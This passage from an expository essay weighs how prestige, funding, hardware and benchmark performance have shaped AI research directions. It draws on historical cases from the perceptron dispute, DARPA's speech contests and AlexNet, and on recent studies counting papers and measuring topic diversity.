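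Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas and relied less on the star's papers. They mostly did not overturn what researchers in the subfield already believed.

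Few of the stars could have used control over funding or journals to keep these people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to discourage outsiders. Consistent with this, papers by non-collaborators rose after the star's death by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and by about 4% in the others. Outsiders also seemed less willing to enter subfields where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, although this is only a correlation.

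This study comes closer than the review experiments to showing that one scientist's standing affects what others work on. But a star's death removes not only a reputation but also a strong competitor, whose large lab might have reached the next result first. Like the third linguist in Bergstrom and colleagues' race, the outsiders may have stayed away because they expected to lose, regardless of how much they admired the star.

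Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields, whereas particle physicists work in a few very large teams because their equipment is expensive. The companies that train the biggest AI models are organized more like particle physics, so the death or departure of one prominent researcher might change little about what they build.

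### The price of changing direction

The terms of a grant can also affect what scientists try. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. HHMI tolerates early failure and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. It funds them for five-year terms and usually renews them at least once, whereas NIH grantees face shorter review cycles. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new lines of research.

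An HHMI appointment brings prestige, money and time, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Prestige alone probably does not explain the difference, since the appointment did little for papers already in print. Similarly, an AI researcher who wants to spend several years on a checkable design before it scores well on any benchmark may need long-term funding more than prestige.

Moving established scientists to a new topic is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how scientists respond when the NIH offers money for work on subjects it has chosen, and found that even a small change of direction takes substantial funding. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more a year.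 Myers describes a move of that size as small in practice. The published paper adds that the targeted grants may still be good value, because more productive scientists pursue them.

If changing direction is this hard, researchers may stay with a method for years because they have already learned it and built a lab around it. An observer might mistake this for loyalty to a prestigious method. Switching may be easier in AI, where researchers who move from one kind of model to another don't have to replace a colony of mice, though they may need new software and skills.

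### How new topics reach computer science departments

A university department takes up a new topic either by hiring someone who already works on it or when one of its own professors switches to it. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, looked at how often each happens in computer science. They used hiring data on 5,032 professors at all 205 doctorate-granting departments in the United States and Canada, and measured a department's prestige by its success in placing its graduates as professors elsewhere. Prestige by that measure is very unequal, and 18 departments had trained half of the professors.

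Morgan and colleagues traced five topics through the titles of about 200,000 papers by 2,583 of these professors. They found 241 cases in which a department took up one of the topics. In 88 of them (37%), the topic arrived with a new professor who already worked on it. In 81% of those 88 cases, the professor had moved from a more prestigious department to a less prestigious one.

Some topics will seem to arrive with new professors by coincidence, because departments hire people all the time. To estimate how often, Morgan and colleagues kept the date of every paper but assigned the titles at random:

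| Topic | Share of adopting departments that got it by hiring | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design (devising rules for auctions and similar systems) | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation (updating a result without starting again) | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modeling (finding themes in large collections of text) | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

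Hiring made a statistically significant difference for every topic except deep learning. This counts against the idea that deep learning spread mainly because prestigious departments sent out graduates to teach it. In about two thirds of the departments that took it up, existing professors began to publish on it. They may have done so because of its good results, as the performance explanation predicts, but they may also have been following grants or fashion.

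Morgan and colleagues suggest that deep learning may have been an especially good idea, or one so popular that people didn't need a new colleague to bring it to them. They also note that they may have missed some cases of hiring, partly because they identified topics by keywords in titles. The result is therefore weak evidence that hiring played no part.

The broader claim in the paper's title depends on a simulation in which an idea starts at one department and can pass to others that have hired its graduates. The simulation represents an idea's quality as its chance of passing along any one of these links. Ideas from prestigious departments spread further because those departments have more graduates in more places. The advantage is greatest for mediocre ideas, while very good ones spread widely from most departments.

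Morgan and colleagues found that they could predict how far an idea spreads from the quantity −p / log(1 − d), where p is the probability that the idea passes along each link, and d is 0.1 if it starts in the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 if it starts in the next tenth, and so on. According to this formula, to spread as far as an idea from the top tenth, an idea from the fifth tenth must be about 6.6 times as likely to pass along each link.

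The simulation assumes that ideas travel mainly through hiring. When Morgan and colleagues also let ideas spread at random to departments they could not otherwise reach, as they might through conferences or reading, the least prestigious departments did only modestly better. However, the simulation may be a poor guide to deep learning, because hiring had no detectable effect on how that topic actually spread.

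### Where language researchers publish

The best-known conferences for natural language processing (NLP) are ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. As work on language models has grown, NLP researchers have increasingly sent papers to general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, measured this shift using about 63,000 papers on language from 2010 to 2026.

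Jurgens compared where 4,181 established authors published in 2015–2020 and in 2021–2026. The share of their papers at general machine-learning venues rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the share in the main programs of the language conferences fell by 19.2 points. Much of that loss went to Findings, whose share rose by 14.8 points. Findings is a newer section of the same conferences for papers that are good enough to publish but don't make the main program.

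Newer researchers also moved toward general machine-learning venues. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published most of their first three lead-author papers at language venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. The share who published mostly at general machine-learning venues rose from 5% to 21%.

One possible attraction of the machine-learning venues is that their papers get more citations. Jurgens used a program that compared titles and abstracts to match each language paper at one of these venues with the three most similar papers from language venues in the same year. The papers at machine-learning venues had about 75% more citations than their matches. Jurgens then compared papers by the same person, for 4,015 authors who had published in both kinds of venue, and the difference rose to about 118%.

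The same-author comparison makes it unlikely that the gap exists only because better-known researchers publish at machine-learning venues. But authors may send their best papers there, and a title and abstract indicate a paper's topic better than its quality. These venues may also have more readers, which would bring more citations regardless of prestige. Jurgens does not claim that moving a paper to one of them would increase its citations.

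The most-cited authors were the least likely to leave the language conferences. Their share of papers there fell 8.4 points less than the least-cited authors' share. Researchers with strong reputations may have less need for a better-cited venue, or they may be more attached to the community where they earned their reputations.

Jurgens also examined whether the authors had changed topics or had started sending work on the same topics to different venues. Changes in where they sent this work accounted for 58% of the gain at the machine-learning venues and almost all of the losses at AAAI and IJCAI, two conferences that cover AI as a whole. The decline at the language venues, however, came mostly from changes of topic.

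These figures depend on broad subject categories, and one of them, "Artificial Intelligence", contained about 74% of the papers. When Jurgens used 50 narrower groups, authors who had moved away from language venues had changed topics noticeably more than those who stayed. The 58% figure may therefore understate how much people's research changed.

A researcher who sends the same paper to a better-cited conference may be responding to status, but she has not built anything different. Her next project might be different if the new reviewers insist on state-of-the-art results, which could discourage work on a design that is easier to check but scores slightly lower. To test this, a study would need to compare the systems researchers built before and after switching conferences with those of colleagues on the same topics who did not switch.

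## What the history of AI shows about status and method

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the best-known AI researchers mostly worked on symbolic AI, in which people wrote facts and rules by hand and a computer combined them to reach conclusions. Researchers who wanted machines to learn from examples had less money and lower standing. Prestige then favored systems whose steps a person could read, the opposite of what critics describe today. Learning methods still took over the field, so prestige alone was not enough to keep a method in use.

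### The perceptron dispute

The perceptron, an early neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, became famous after a press release in 1958. The machine multiplied each input, such as the brightness of one spot in an image, by a number called a weight. It then added the results and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. After an error, it adjusted the weights.

Rosenblatt's most prominent critic was Marvin Minsky, a former high school classmate who had become a leader of symbolic AI at MIT. Olazaran (1991) interviewed people on both sides for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, and Minsky told him that perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the work didn't seem to be going anywhere. Minsky and Seymour Papert, a colleague, spent years working out what the machines could not do, and published their proofs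 in *Perceptrons* in 1969.

A perceptron with a single layer of weights cannot do some simple tasks, such as answering yes only when exactly one of two lamps is on. Suppose the lamps have weights a and b, and the perceptron answers yes when the total weight of the lit lamps exceeds a threshold t. With both lamps off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t must be at least 0. With one lamp on, the answer should be yes, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both lamps are on.

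A network with a second layer can solve this problem, but researchers in the 1960s had no good way to train one. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only single-layer machines, and their pessimism about deeper networks was an intuition. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine was not typical, and that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Most of the field nevertheless took Minsky and Papert's book as a verdict on all neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading won out because symbolic AI was gaining authority and resources.

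Much of the money for AI followed reputation. According to Koch and Peterson, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, had a policy of funding people and not projects. In 1963 it gave MIT $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky, and it gave millions more each year to a few leaders at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. One of them, Edward Feigenbaum, recalled that their students were "in" and other people were not. Even in the 1980s, the agency's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the research. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when the researchers gave talks.

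But perceptrons also had technical problems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up on neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, three years before the book appeared. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's work at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless because the technology to build it properly did not exist. Digital computers were improving fast, and they suited symbolic programs better than they suited networks of many units working at once.

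Olazaran's method makes it hard to weigh these problems against reputation. He starts from the principle that a controversy decides which side counts as technically superior, so superiority can't explain how the controversy ended. This rules out performance as an explanation before he looks at the evidence. His interviews are good evidence that rivalry and money affected the outcome, but they don't show whether neural networks would have done much better in the 1970s with more money and a better reputation.

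### How the common task framework worked

Speech recognition also had a poor reputation. In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Within the field, engineers who used statistics ranked below those who used theories of language. John Makhoul, who worked on statistical recognizers at the research company BBN, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering." Makhoul's side later won, and Koch and Peterson's account includes no linguist from the time giving the other view.

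The statistical method was the hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, which correspond roughly to the sounds a speaker means to make. Each state is more likely to produce some stretches of audio than others. Engineers estimate these probabilities from recordings, and the program then searches for the words most likely to have produced a given recording. In a rule-based recognizer, experts instead write the rules for identifying sounds and words.

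In 1985, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a way to compare such systems without settling the argument about theory. It became known as the common task framework. Pallett, in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, records how the first test was supposed to work:

1. Every team worked on the same task, which was to transcribe spoken sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
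2. Texas Instruments recorded people reading the sentences. Teams could train their systems on about half of the recordings, and the organizers kept the rest for tests.
3. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, chose the test sentences and sent them out shortly before the results were due.
4. Teams could not tune their systems by running them on the test sentences over and over, although the rule had broad exceptions.
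5. Software compared each transcript with the correct words and counted how many the system had gotten wrong, left out or added.
6. The teams reported their scores at a joint meeting.

Suppose a speaker reads a ten-word sentence, and the system gets nine words right, gets one wrong and adds one that nobody said. It recognized 90% of the words correctly, but its error rate is 20% because the added word also counts as an error.

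Under Sears's plan, the team with the best score would get the grant and all the teams would share their methods. DARPA could then see what it was getting for its money even if its managers did not understand the systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits the agency's authority and resources with making this kind of test normal in AI, and says it encouraged the move from symbolic AI to machine learning.

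### The contests of 1987 and 1988

Two teams entered the first contest. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon, one of the places DARPA had favored for decades, entered a rule-based system, and BBN entered a statistical one, a hidden Markov model. By Koch and Peterson's account, BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical system beat the rule-based one decisively.

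The official test record makes the first result look less impressive. As Pallett, in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, explains, the two teams did not take the same test in 1987:

| | BBN, 1987 | Carnegie Mellon, 1987 | Common test, June 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded test sentences | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Speakers | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Had the system trained on the speakers' voices? | Yes | No | Depended on the system |
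| Same sentences for every team? | No | No | Yes |
| Scoring software | Each team's own | Each team's own | Shared |

BBN had the easier task, because a recognizer does better with a voice it has already heard. *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) describes a related experiment in which BBN's system was given 28 minutes of speech from each speaker before it was tested. A narrow win under such conditions is weak evidence of which method was better. The 1988 test was fairer, because the organizers chose one set of sentences to compare the systems directly.

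About a year after the first contest, researchers at Carnegie Mellon, one of the most prestigious centers of symbolic AI, had switched to the unfashionable method. By April 1988 they were reporting results for SPHINX, a new recognizer that was also based on hidden Markov models.

Learned statistics had replaced hand-written rules in parts of the winning system, but it still had separate parts that engineers could inspect and test, rather than being end-to-end. BBN's final report to DARPA has separate chapters on the system's knowledge of words and their sounds, its language models, and its search methods. The 1988 tests also included a grammar, written at BBN, that listed which words could follow which and cut the number of plausible next words from about 1,000 to about 60. In the October 1987 tests, the best systems recognized about 96% of words, while the worst results without any grammar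 were around 20%.

### How the score became a source of standing

A shared score helps people whose work others look down on. Reviewers in Huber and colleagues' experiment rated a paper far more highly when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on it, but scoring software gives a system the same result whoever built it. Not all experts liked being scored this way. The linguist Mark Liberman told Koch and Peterson that one colleague complained it was "like being in first grade again."

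The practice soon spread beyond DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online so that researchers everywhere could test their methods on the same data. Conferences began to hold their own competitions, some sponsored by companies. Top scores became a condition for publishing at the best venues, so testing on shared data, which had let outsiders prove themselves, also became the way to advance a career.

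Koch and Peterson argue that judging work by benchmark scores made researchers more cautious. The safest way to get a top score is to slightly improve the current best system. An entirely new design has to beat a system that hundreds of people have already refined. *Position* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the field today, where researchers still judge work largely by benchmark scores.

Accuracy scores also left out other qualities, including how easy a system is to check. Early machine-learning papers often included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs.

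### Neural networks before and after 2012

Neural networks came back in the late 1980s, after researchers popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backward from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. But neural networks did not become the dominant approach. Pat Langley, who edited machine learning's first journal, told Koch and Peterson that the field went through fashions that depended on a mixture of theory, performance and hype. Support vector machines, which separate categories of data by the widest possible margin, became popular in the mid-1990s partly because they came with mathematical guarantees.

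By the early 2000s, neural networks were out of favor again. Training them was slow, took a lot of trial and error, and did not always find a good solution. Some of their supporters remember their reputation as worse than these problems alone might suggest. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing minds.

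Those results came in 2012 at the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Its design was nearly the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. AlexNet's designers could train a network this large because they had 1.3 million labeled images and ran the training on graphics processors.

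*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) examined how established researchers responded, following 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before 2013. For each year, a program scored how similar a person's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2013, a 10-point increase in similarity was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a drop of 1.8 percentile points in citations. The drop was close to zero until 2015 and grew over the following years.

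Successful researchers seem to have stayed closer to their earlier work, though fame may not be the reason. For each additional paper a researcher had published the year before, her new work was about 3 points closer to her old work. Citations made much less difference, with a change of only about 1.5 points between the bottom and top of the citation ranking. A team whose projects are going well would probably stick with them even if nobody admired it. Bao and colleagues also compared each researcher mainly with herself in other years, so their results show little about how famous researchers differ from unknown ones.

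### The case that benchmarks led to a monoculture

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences for words associated with five approaches, to estimate how many papers on each appeared from 1993 to 2018. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level.

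Because the field was growing so fast, a method that produced the same number of papers each year made up a shrinking share of the total. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 200 are about support vector machines, their share is 20%. If the total grows to 4,000 and the 200 stays the same, their share falls to 5%. This can happen without anyone abandoning the older method, as long as most newcomers choose something else.

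Koch and Peterson's explanation includes corporate resources as well as benchmarks. Accuracy kept rising as networks and datasets grew, so researchers needed more computing power than most universities could afford. The large technology companies had the computers, the data, and a commercial reason to prefer predictable gains. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed improvement without needing an intellectual breakthrough. In 2022, the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

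Researchers' idea of good work also changed. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award in 2017 for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In their speech, they recalled how the "rigor police" at the NeurIPS conference had once kept them honest about their mathematics, and compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, answered that ignoring a method that works because there is no theory of it is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

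This history supports the claim that incentives helped narrow the field, but money and performance also contributed, and the paper counts cannot separate the three influences. The counts also do not measure the decline of modular engineering, since a neural network can be one part of a modular system.

### What cheaper computing explains

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton gives a simpler account of the same events. He argues that researchers build their own knowledge into a system because it helps in the short term and is satisfying. Their progress eventually slows, while computing gets cheaper and someone with a more general method uses the extra power to overtake them.

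The argument depends on how long a research project lasts. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. Over a two-year project, a researcher who adds expert knowledge may well do better than one who waits for faster machines. After ten years a dollar buys 32 times as much, and a method that can use all of it may be far ahead. Speech recognition in 1987 still needed much more computing power. Pallett records that when visitors read sentences aloud to test the systems, only three to five sentences had been processed within half an hour.

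Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision. Prestige doesn't explain it well, because the losing methods relied on human expertise, which researchers admired. In chess and Go, the winning methods at first used brute calculation that experts looked down on. If prestige had mattered most, the experts' methods should have survived.

The argument has problems as history. Sutton picked his examples because they fit, and did not list cases in which adding knowledge kept helping. He dates the decisive speech contest to the 1970s, while Koch and Peterson place it in 1987 and 1988. His lesson is also about computing power in general, not end-to-end learning. As he says himself, learning played little part in the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. It won by searching through huge numbers of possible moves.

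Sutton allows that status and pride played some part. He writes that researchers have "psychological commitments" to their approach, and that the defeated chess experts "were not good losers". This might explain why they did not switch methods sooner, but in his account it did not change who won.

### What the available machines explain

Cheaper computing helps some methods more than others. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the hardware and software available at the time have often determined which ideas succeeded.

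Her main example is the long wait for neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by 1989, but training a network involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors did this badly because they had to fetch the numbers through a narrow channel to memory. Graphics processors, developed for video games, could do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

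Symbolic AI had benefited from a similar advantage. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logic well but are awkward for neural networks. Some specialized computers of the 1980s also suited these languages better. A few teams built chips for neural networks but had too few buyers to fund further development.

Hooker's account explains the timing much better than prestige does. LeNet and AlexNet had nearly the same design, and a change in the reputation of neural networks cannot have made AlexNet so much more accurate. Hooker's account can also explain why some alternatives remain rare. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that spiking networks, whose units send signals only when their inputs change, never became popular, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips made for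 transformers, the design behind most language models, could hold back other ways of generating text.

Hardware does not explain every neglected idea. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe another feature of biological neurons, which transform each input before adding the inputs together. Engineers could often copy this by changing one line of code and run it on the same chips, but few have adopted it. The rest may have tried it and seen no benefit, or they may never have had a reason to try, since copying biology does not in itself earn a top score.

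The hardware lottery is also hard to test. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines, so a supporter of almost any unpopular method can blame the hardware.

### How much prestige adds

Prestige may explain how long researchers kept working on methods that were about to lose and ignored the ones that would replace them. The history of neural networks gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Twenty-three years passed between LeNet in 1989 and AlexNet in 2012, and for most of that time researchers lacked suitable chips and enough labeled images. The first experiments with graphics processors that Hooker cites are from 2004, a convincing demonstration followed in 2007, and the ImageNet dataset appeared in 2009. Once researchers had both the chips and the images, the field took only about three or four more years to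 change direction.

This suggests that stigma alone delayed neural networks by a few years rather than decades. That estimate could be too low, because if the method had been more respected in the 1990s, more people might have worked on it, and one of them might have tried graphics processors or collected a large image dataset sooner. Prestige can also affect which hardware gets built. Hooker notes that companies paid for specialized chess computers when most such hardware was a poor investment, because beating a human champion brought so much attention.

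The causes also affect each other. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that hardware guides research and that the dominant approach in turn influences which hardware companies build. At each turning point, the status of a method also changed along with several other things. In the late 1980s, DARPA began to reward scores, computers improved, and the statistical recognizers did well. After 2012, neural networks had the best results, ran on chips that were already on sale, and attracted companies that could make money from them.

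The shifts in speech, vision and language aren't three independent tests, because researchers in these fields read each other's papers, bought the same chips and often had the same funders. A success in one field could easily set off a change in the others.

Comparing countries isolates the effect of status a little better. After the perceptron dispute, neural network research nearly disappeared in the United States, but Olazaran found that it stayed relatively strong in Europe, where much of it was tied to psychology and the study of the brain. An important British government report in 1973 gave this work as much attention as symbolic AI. Researchers on both sides of the Atlantic lacked the chips that neural networks needed, so hardware is unlikely to explain why more Europeans stayed with them. The work's higher standing in Europe might explain it, but European researchers also had different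 funders and were often trying to understand brains instead of building useful machines.

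## Paper counts and benchmark audits

Five leading AI conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) published 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. In the same period, language models went from a minor topic to the largest one. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) traced the change through 80,814 papers from these conferences by counting how many had each keyword every year. A program extracted the keywords from each paper's title and author-supplied keyword list.

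Counts like these show where researchers put their effort, but not why. A topic may grow because it is prestigious or because its methods work.

### The rise of language models

Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. The number was 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Because the conferences were growing too, the share of papers rose more slowly than the number:

| Keyword | Earlier count | Share of that year's papers | Count in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
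|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 944 (2023) | 8% | 3,720 | 19% |
| Diffusion models (which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step) | 757 (2023) | 6% | 2,101 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good outcomes) | 138 (2017) | 6% | 1,202 | 6% |

The number of papers on reinforcement learning grew almost ninefold in eight years, yet its share hardly changed.

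The number of papers without a language-model keyword also grew, from 11,177 in 2023 to 16,080 in 2025, an increase of 44%. Khanbayov and Kurban found that older subjects such as optimization and graph neural networks still produced many papers at NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, although their share fell. Older subjects did worse at the language conference ACL. The number of papers there on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, and some narrower subjects, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to, leveled off or declined.

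The size of the shift also depends on which papers count. Counting only those with the exact label "large language models" cuts the 2025 total from 3,720 to about 1,296, or 7% of all papers.

Like Koch and Peterson's counts, these figures do not measure end-to-end learning, and some of the papers are about modular or hybrid systems. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a search program finds relevant passages and the model writes an answer based on them. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can check whether the search returned the wrong passages. Papers on this design rose from 22 in 2024 to 97 in 2025. Papers under one of several labels for agents, in which a model uses other software to carry out a task, rose from 12 to 51. Some of the growth in language-model research is therefore in work on systems with separate parts.

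The timing of the surge does little to distinguish prestige from other possible causes. The surge followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which within a few months showed what language models could do, attracted investors and made the subject famous.

Khanbayov and Kurban also suggest that researchers choose topics that are less than about three years old, have grown at least 2.5 times in the past year, appear at several conferences and build on clear founding papers. A researcher who followed this advice would be choosing a topic largely because other people were choosing it. When Khanbayov and Kurban tried a similar rule on data up to 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics it picked went on to triple in size, but that was twice the success rate of picking at random.

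Researchers may follow the crowd for information rather than status, since other people's choices are some evidence of what works. But in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, scientists who favored approaches others had tried did worse than those who ignored their colleagues.

### Whether AI research has become narrower

A single fast-growing topic does not tell us how varied the whole field is. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured variety directly, using AI papers posted to a large online archive up to August 2020. A program sorted the words in the papers' abstracts into more than 550 topics. They then calculated three kinds of diversity:

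- **Balance** measures how evenly the papers are spread. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares. Four topics with 25% each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the sum is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, and the higher number means less balance.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** also considers how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, and adds up the results. Two similar topics with half the papers each and a distance of 0.2 give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Two very different topics with a distance of 0.9 give 0.225.
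- **Weitzman diversity** depends only on the distances between topics. A field in which 99% of papers are on one subject can still score well if somebody is working on very different ones.

By the first two measures, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying in 2017. The third measure was less consistent, but mostly rose earlier and then leveled off. Klinger and colleagues got broadly similar results when they changed how they selected papers and identified topics, though in some versions of the analysis diversity fell toward the end.

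Topic diversity rose after 2012, which Klinger and colleagues think reflects the use of deep learning in many new settings. The rise does not easily fit a simple account in which deep learning narrowed the field as soon as it succeeded. But it is compatible with the monoculture of methods that Koch and Peterson describe, because Klinger and colleagues' topics include applications as well as methods. If one team uses a neural network to read hospital scans and another uses a similar network to recommend films, they increase the diversity of topics but not of methods.

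The decline in the share of topics linked to symbolic AI, including automated proof, is more relevant to the critics' claim. Statistical methods other than deep learning also lost a little share from the mid-2010s. Both lost share during a boom in which 60% of all the AI papers in the archive appeared after 2018, so the declines do not mean that people were abandoning the older methods.

More recent data have a similar limitation. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) grouped 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning by topic and compared 2022–2024 with 2019–2021. One topic centered on diffusion models grew 2.7 times. The five topics that declined the most were all in machine learning, and one about fast approximate calculation fell by half.

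This may not contradict the finding that older subjects were not declining at NeurIPS, where all of these machine-learning papers came from. Muntakim and colleagues aimed to collect about 1,500 papers per field each year, however many the conferences published. A topic that produces the same number of papers while its conference doubles in size will make up a smaller share of a sample like this. One of the declining topics was training very deep networks, which is part of deep learning itself. Researchers may have moved on from it because the problem no longer slowed their work.

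A more direct test of the critics' claim would compare the share of papers on hybrid systems and formal verification with how well these approaches performed against end-to-end systems on the same tasks. If that share fell while their relative performance held steady, performance would be a poor explanation for the fall.

### Companies and leading universities

Companies tend to study a narrower range of subjects than universities. Klinger and colleagues drew repeated random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, half of the samples from papers with a company author and half from papers without one. The company papers were less diverse on every measure they used. Companies were more likely to write about online advertising, product recommendations and making better use of graphics processors. Universities did relatively more work on healthcare, law, ethics and symbolic methods.

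Companies' interest in studying what they can sell would explain this difference, but some of the narrowest research came from universities, which sell very little. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organizations, adjusting for how much each had published and whether it was a company. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft. Smaller universities in other countries were often more varied.

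If the most prestigious universities concentrate on the same subjects as companies, prestige might be part of the reason. But these universities also worked with companies more than others did, and 60% of all company papers had a university co-author. They may have adopted the companies' interests while using their data and computers. Smaller universities may have studied a wider range of subjects because they could not afford to do the same research as companies, and Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may come from inertia or a lack of skills.

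The estimates for individual organizations are also very uncertain. Even the general difference between companies and other organizations was statistically significant at the 5% level in only three of the 12 versions of this analysis that used balance or Rao-Stirling diversity.

Papers with a company author had about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers. They still had about twice as many after allowing for topic, year and the size of the collaboration. Other researchers may pay more attention to a paper because Google's name is on it, as reviewers seemed to do at WSDM. They may also cite it because the company had the computing power to run a better experiment, or because it released code they could use.

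Companies dominate the building of large models even more than the writing of papers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that companies' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Cost alone can explain this, without prestige, because few universities can pay for the necessary computers. As a result, university researchers who want to study the most capable systems often have to work on designs that companies have already chosen.

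### Software engineering turns to AI

Software engineers have spent decades studying how to build reliable systems from parts that people can test. If AI is drawing researchers out of that field, it may produce fewer ideas for checkable designs. Henley argues in *Dear researchers* that this is happening. In 2025, AI appeared in a third of the research papers and two thirds of the industry papers at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. An earlier study found that AI was not among the field's ten most popular topics from 1992 to 2016.

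Before ChatGPT, the main speakers at such conferences often discussed safety, testing and ways to monitor software as it runs. Henley thinks these subjects now get too little attention, and points to a series of failures at large cloud companies in 2025. One estimate put losses from a 15-hour Amazon outage at up to $581 million.

His article is an opinion piece and does not count papers on reliability. A paper that "involves AI" may be about using AI to find bugs or about testing AI systems, so the one third could include a good deal of reliability research. The outages show that reliable software is valuable, but not that more academic research would have prevented them.

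Henley's description of the incentives is more informative. Funding agencies ask for proposals on AI, universities advertise jobs in it, and his own AI papers get cited far more often than his other work. The grants are a financial incentive, while the citations are closer to prestige. In Kleinberg and Oren's model, crowding should eventually lead some researchers to switch topics, because they have to share the credit with more people. Henley's experience suggests that the credit available for AI papers has so far grown along with the number of researchers, though he is only one researcher.

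He compares the situation to the history of bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. Doctors were interested in using them as treatments in the early 1900s, but most researchers turned to antibiotics after the discovery of penicillin in 1928. Interest returned in the 2000s as more bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. The comparison supports his warning that a neglected idea may be needed later. It does not suggest that prestige caused the neglect, because antibiotics worked so well that a researcher who cared only about curing patients might have made the same choice.

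### What a benchmark score leaves out

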